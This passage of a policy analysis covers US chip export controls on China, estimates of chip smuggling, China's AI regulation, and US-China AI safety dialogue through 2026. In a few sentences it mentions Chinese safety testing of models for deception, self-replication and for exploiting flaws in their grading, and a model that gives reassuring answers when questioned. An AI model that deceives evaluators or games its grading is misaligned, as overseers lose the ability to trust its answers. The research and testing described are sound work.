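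A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), objects that the rule covers the hardware but not the renting itself. This is slightly overstated, because the rule also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts using them for large Chinese customers. But whether it applies depends on what suppliers know about those customers. A bill that would directly control remote access passed the House 369 to 22 in January and is now before the Senate.

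Moonshot expects the rule to hurt it. The company usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with its plans say the interval could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot may well keep some of that compute through licences or loopholes.

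### How many chips China gets

Huang's figure for smuggling looks about right for the time. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited mid-2024 reporting on eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 imply that roughly 65,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same processing power) were smuggled in the first half of the year. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for all of 2024.

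The trade then grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined an estimate based on chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains with another based on sellers on China's grey market. The publicly alleged cases come to almost 300,000. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company. Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records provide a rough check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

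At the median estimate, smuggled chips would provide about a third of the AI compute inside China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates provide a quarter of China's total compute. If both figures are right, smuggled and rented chips together supply about half of the compute Chinese companies use.

Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Estimates of its 2025 output ranged from 200,000, the Commerce Department's figure, to about 400,000, while Nvidia made four to five million better chips. Huawei planned to make 600,000 in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report discussed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huawei's past output may overstate what China's factories can produce, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million of the silicon dies for Huawei's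 AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next major chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). It is also developing its own memory, though its chips still trail Nvidia's best (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). Better designs don't increase the supply of wafers, and 15 companies are competing for the limited seven-nanometre production of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer (Liang and Li, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*), but that may still be very little compute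 because the market is short of chips.

EUV is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huang also thought EUV might become possible at about that time.

### The case for the controls

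Chris McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's weakness shows the controls are working. McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so America's lead in AI comes only from compute. The important measure is total compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each.

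On that measure, he puts Huawei's production at under 3% of Nvidia's total in 2025 and about 1% in 2027. Doubling his assumptions about Huawei's production raises those figures to 5% and 2%. The share falls even as Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia is improving faster. Under the two companies' roadmaps from 2025, Nvidia's best chip would go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's new schedule narrows that gap somewhat but doesn't change the conclusion. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

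His best evidence is Huawei's history. In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC manufactured it. Then the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Huawei made no AI chips after that until 2024, and that the one it then made was substantially worse than its rivals. Huawei could evidently still design chips, so losing TSMC is by far the most likely explanation.

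Huang is less convincing about Beijing's motives. He thought China was almost certainly refusing H20s as a ploy to get better chips, but when Washington then offered the H200, China refused that too. Protecting Huawei's home market explains both refusals better. Still, the licence requests, which cover 3.4 million chips, suggest that the companies themselves badly want Nvidia hardware.

### The case against

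The writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that the controls have failed. The evidence is that four years after the 2022 rules, Kimi K3 and other Chinese models came within months of the frontier, and smuggled and rented chips helped produce them. If the controls were meant to keep China from building such models at all, they did fail.

But export controls can still raise China's costs even when some chips are smuggled in. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI's figures also imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Before the controls, China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. Revenue and compute are different measures, and the American spending boom would have reduced China's share anyway, but the contrast would be hard to explain if the controls had no effect.

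Others accept that the controls worked at first but think Chinese adaptation is eroding them, as the Asia Society argued in a report from the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The H800 clusters are an early example of this adaptation. Huawei now links 384 of its chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each. Some of this adaptation helps less than it seems to. American labs can also use most published efficiency techniques, and they gain more from them because they have more chips. Huawei's large systems don't solve its chip shortage, since each one uses hundreds of chips. Domestic chipmaking is the adaptation that could permanently end the controls' effect, but it is also the slowest.

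An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that the controls also bind Chinese companies closer to the state. A company that can't buy from Nvidia may depend on officials for subsidised compute, a place in the queue for Huawei chips or permission to import. The controls could have this effect even if they slow China down, and it would be a serious drawback, since they are partly meant to keep advanced AI away from the Chinese military. But Beijing was investing heavily in chips long before 2022, and it told companies not to buy H200s after Washington had agreed to their sale. Relaxing the controls would therefore not necessarily make companies less dependent on the state.

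### What could settle it

The gap between American and Chinese models cannot show whether the controls work. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind. The controls caused the whole gap if Chinese models would otherwise have been level, but they had no effect on it if American companies would have led by seven months anyway because they spend more. The gap could even shrink while the controls were working, if Chinese labs were learning quickly from American models.

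It can also hide a shortage of compute. McGuire notes that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year. At that pace, a lab that always has a tenth of the leader's compute matches the leader's largest run about 19 months later. If its models are only six months behind, it has made up the rest through better methods or copying, and more chips might have narrowed the gap further.

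Better evidence would come from cases where the controls changed and little else did, as when Huawei lost access to TSMC's chip manufacturing. The price of smuggled chips would also help, because if Chinese buyers stopped paying extra for them, the controls would no longer be keeping chips scarce. Large deliveries of H200s to China would test the effect of loosening the controls, since Chinese labs should speed up if a lack of compute is holding them back.

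The November rule may provide the best test so far, because it should hit labs that rent chips abroad much harder than labs with chips at home. Release dates alone won't show the rule's effect, because models can be late for other reasons. The Business Times reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. The distillation crackdown affects both groups of labs, so if those that relied on rented chips slow down more after February, the difference is probably due to the rule.

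## How seriously China takes AI safety, and what cooperation has followed

Huang told 80,000 Hours that the Communist Party's biggest worry about AI was losing control of information. Extreme risks came second, but people discussed them openly at a high political level, and he thought talk of superintelligence was more acceptable in Chinese politics than in American politics. He had not seen Chinese officials send a costly signal, an action that shows commitment because it requires giving something up. He pointed out that most Americans also tell pollsters they are concerned about AI, but that this doesn't show they would accept slower growth or fewer tools to prevent a catastrophe. He had seen few costly signals elsewhere, even from the top AI labs, whose safety research also helps them sell products.

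Two of Huang's examples of high-level concern are weaker than he made them sound. He said China had warned the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people had not yet given superintelligence any reason to protect them. The warning came from Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom the Council had invited as an expert, and China's ambassador spoke separately. Huang also cited a speech on general AI that Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI, a government-backed lab in Beijing, gave to a political advisory body. Zhu had been urging China to pursue general AI as it once pursued the atomic bomb, which is closer to racing than to caution.

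A simple model shows when an action reveals whether a government fears extreme risk. Suppose the action brings benefits worth *r* that are unrelated to extreme risk, such as a better reputation, and drawbacks worth *c*. A government that fears extreme risk also gains *s* from reducing it. An indifferent government acts only if *r* is greater than *c*, while a worried one acts if *r* + *s* is greater than *c*. The action therefore tells them apart only when *c* lies between *r* and *r* + *s*. If *r* is 1 and *s* is 3, both would give a speech with no drawbacks, only the worried government would take a measure with drawbacks of 2, and neither would take one with drawbacks of 5. So a government that refuses a measure with very large drawbacks may still be worried, and one that accepts a measure with substantial drawbacks may be doing it for other benefits.

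### Rules built for censorship

China's AI rules place a real burden on companies, but they also give the Party a great deal of control, so they are weak evidence of how much it fears extreme risks. Huang considered three sets of rules the most enforceable, all issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet.

The first rules covered recommendation algorithms. Toutiao, a news app from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, picked different stories for each reader, which alarmed officials used to deciding the headlines for everyone. The rules let the CAC supervise what such algorithms promote and also addressed the treatment of delivery workers. They introduced a report, voluntary at first, in which a company describes an algorithm's inputs and outputs.

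In 2022 the CAC regulated deepfakes. Users had to register with their real identity, and providers had to watermark generated images and refuse some requests. A provider could also record a forbidden request in a database and link it to the user's ID number. Rules on generative AI followed in 2023, with a draft only months after ChatGPT appeared. Models had to follow socialist values, and systems able to influence public opinion had to pass a review. The draft also set a deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, but the CAC dropped the deadline after companies objected. Compliance with some requirements, such as unbiased training data, is impossible to check. Companies therefore tend to get into trouble after a public incident, and how strictly officials apply the rules depends on the political mood.

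These rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a lab can train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking them. Someone could steal that model, or the lab could lose control of it, before any release. Huang thought Beijing left this gap deliberately to avoid slowing down companies that were trying to catch up.

But he thought the same machinery could be very powerful for enforcing safety rules. The CAC already reviews AI systems, collects information about them and can ban them. It could also test whether they help with hacking or biological weapons, without China having to create a new agency, though it would need a wider mandate to cover training. Huang also thought the Party had its own reasons to want such rules. Untraceable AI agents causing havoc online would threaten its control, and disasters can damage an authoritarian government's legitimacy, as Chernobyl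 did in the Soviet Union and COVID did in China.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easy to move from one kind of rule to the other. In his 2023 column, Huang noted that the official English version of China's Global AI Governance Initiative used "security" where earlier statements had used "safety". Researchers who worry about runaway AI can use the double meaning to present their concerns as a matter of national security, which carries political weight. But an official who promises AI *anquan* may mean only that chatbots won't discuss Tiananmen Square, so the specific risks a document lists are a better guide to its meaning than the word itself.

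### What Chinese researchers test

Most Chinese alignment work in 2024 aimed to stop models from saying things the Party disliked. Companies had a strong incentive to do this, and Huang knew of firms that had collapsed after a product offended the Party or joked about Xi. The techniques are largely the same as those used for other kinds of safety, including training on human feedback and attacking one's own model to find weaknesses. Chinese researchers call such attacks blue-teaming instead of red-teaming because red is China's colour.

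Huang thought the Chinese research community was less mature on catastrophic risks. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, had published a test for AI "consciousness" that looked for appeals for rights and hostility to humanity. The test relied on questioning the model, so a deceptive model could give reassuring answers, and its answers wouldn't show whether it could copy itself to another computer. Shanghai AI Lab's work impressed him more. Its researchers had studied how to combine open models to produce harmful content, how to reverse a model's safety training, and how models learn to exploit flaws in their grading.

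He also pointed to a document in which TC260, a Chinese standards body, told companies to "pay special attention" to models' ability to deceive people and to replicate or modify themselves, and to their abilities in hacking and in biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. These are clearly the kinds of risk that worry Western safety researchers. But the document sets exact pass marks only for content, not for deception. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

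Testing for severe risks has since improved. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the lab released test results alongside it. Its researchers tested Chinese and foreign models for risks including hacking, deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons, and rated the results green, yellow or red. No model was rated red, but the researchers could not rule out that most belonged in yellow for biology and chemistry.

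Publishing such results takes work and can embarrass developers, so it is better evidence of concern about safety than a speech. But the results did not force the lab to hold back a profitable product. Zhipu had to decide whether to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3, and it published them despite the model's hacking ability. Keeping them private would have been stronger evidence, because Chinese companies win users by giving models away.

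### The law that Huang expected

Huang thought China would probably pass a national AI law eventually, unless it became worried about slowing development. Two groups of Chinese scholars had circulated drafts, and many people in this field were talking to American and British researchers. He reasoned that China would lose little by passing the law because its labs were not at the frontier.

The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. China has instead introduced narrower rules. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for better monitoring of AI risks and support for AI research. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules on chatbots that act as human companions. A national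 safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of human control but isn't binding.

Huang's reasoning may explain why the general law stalled. A country gives up little by adopting strict rules for frontier models when it has no such models, and much more once it has them. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Beijing put more emphasis on AI as a source of growth and didn't go ahead with the law. The economy was also weak, so the timing doesn't prove that competition stopped it.

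### A safety institute that doesn't test models

Huang wanted China to create an AI safety authority, perhaps under the science or industry ministry, to coordinate domestic safety rules and serve as a contact for foreign safety institutes. China has since set up a body that serves as the contact, but it doesn't coordinate domestic rules.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 during the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. They credibly claim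 government support, but the exact relationship is unclear.

Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test models itself. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which are all members, do run tests, including on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The arrangement also means the government does not have to choose one organisation to lead, so the contest between agencies that Huang described remains unsettled.

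CnAISDA required little of Beijing because it put no new limits on developers, but it gave more influence to people who had warned for years about catastrophic risk.

### Concern or diplomacy?

Those people are the best reason to think Chinese concern is real. Singer and colleagues judge that CnAISDA's experts appear genuinely worried, and suggest that a 2025 speech by Xi showed their influence. Beijing got a more concrete reason to worry in April 2026, when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies could find security holes in China's telephone networks and infrastructure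 while keeping the tools from China. This motive is believable because it requires no concern for humanity in general. But it gives Beijing much more reason to want limits on misuse and a way to defuse cyber incidents than to slow its own labs. Lee expects China to write guardrails for AI agents while deploying the agents faster.

The case that China's safety language mainly serves control and diplomacy rests on the country's record. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance with AI, though its own police practised it on a vast scale. Its signature on a statement about extreme risk is therefore weak evidence that it takes such risk seriously. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

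China's proposals for global AI governance also serve its own interests. Huang found two core demands in them besides security. One was equal access to AI for every country, a principle Beijing also uses against American chip controls. The other was sovereignty, which he paraphrased as "leave us alone". China prefers to negotiate at the United Nations, where developing countries have more influence than in groups of rich ones. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Helping these countries use AI may cost money, but it also gives China influence, so it is weak evidence of concern about safety. The demand for sovereignty could also hinder safety, because any agreement to limit dangerous training would require outsiders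 to check Chinese labs.

Both readings are partly right because they describe different people. Many of the scientists are worried, and the leadership now seems worried about cyberattacks. But Beijing has not clearly accepted slower AI progress to reduce an extreme risk, so Huang's verdict still holds.

The US government does no better on the same test. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. After meeting Xi in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The chip controls cost American companies sales, but they also hold back a rival, so Washington could want them even if it had no fear of extreme risk. The clearest costly signal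 came from a company, Anthropic, which gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, though it also gained a reputation for caution and made the model harder for competitors to copy.

### What Huang wanted the two countries to do

Huang did not think costly signals were necessarily the first thing to ask for. He wanted to use the time to build a shared understanding of the risks and the institutions to deal with them. If American and Chinese rules used similar tests and definitions, a later agreement would be much easier to reach.

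He also proposed that China sign an expanded version of the voluntary commitments that American companies had made to the White House. These covered testing their own models for flaws by attacking them, letting independent experts evaluate the models, sharing information about dangers with the government and funding safety research. In return, the United States would adopt useful Chinese commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry body. These resemble what Huang proposed, but they were not part of an exchange with the United States, and companies face no penalty for breaking them.

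In Huang's account, some track two dialogues bring researchers together so that ideas spread. Others let former officials work out the details of a policy before governments take it up, or make sure that senior people know whom to call in a crisis. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had run one for four or five years, and it had made progress on defining military AI systems. Another, run by the Safe AI Forum, produced a 2023 statement calling on companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would be a very costly signal from any company that did it.

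CnAISDA is some evidence that informal contact works, since no treaty required it. Singer and colleagues trace it to Chinese scientists who joined international meetings and statements, then built an institution that suited China's politics. These contacts don't fully explain it, because Beijing's wish to take part in international discussions also helped.

### From honeymoon to hotline

Huang called 2024 "somewhat of a honeymoon period", in which governments could talk pleasantly about AI risk because they had not yet worked out how it affected their core interests. He feared the talks would become hollow unless they moved on to precise problems. The US and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the official dialogue then lapsed.

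Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years according to Fudan University (2026), restarted it. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from a Tsinghua research centre, records that the leaders agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI. With Mythos, the talks had the kind of precise problem Huang wanted. At the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested that Washington consider letting China use such models for defence. That would be a far more concrete reassurance than anything Huang offered in 2024, but it would be risky because the same models can also find security holes to attack.

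The first meeting took place in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tying AI to trade could provide the penalty for racing that Huang wanted, but neither government has announced one. It also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt the safety talks.

Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described the subject as artificial intelligence, although the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would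 tell the other. Setting up the channel is easy, but admitting that a domestic company had lost control of an AI agent would be embarrassing, so the first such call would be better evidence that a country takes AI safety seriously.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said no major military operation should start without one, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would rule out an AI system starting a war by itself, but it might still allow the weapon Huang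 feared, which reacts within a second, if a person had approved the operation beforehand. Bessent described no way to check compliance. Washington had tightened its chip controls that same week, and Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.

Before the summit, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, wanted them to go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a duty could delay profitable models, so both governments would have to give something up to accept it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
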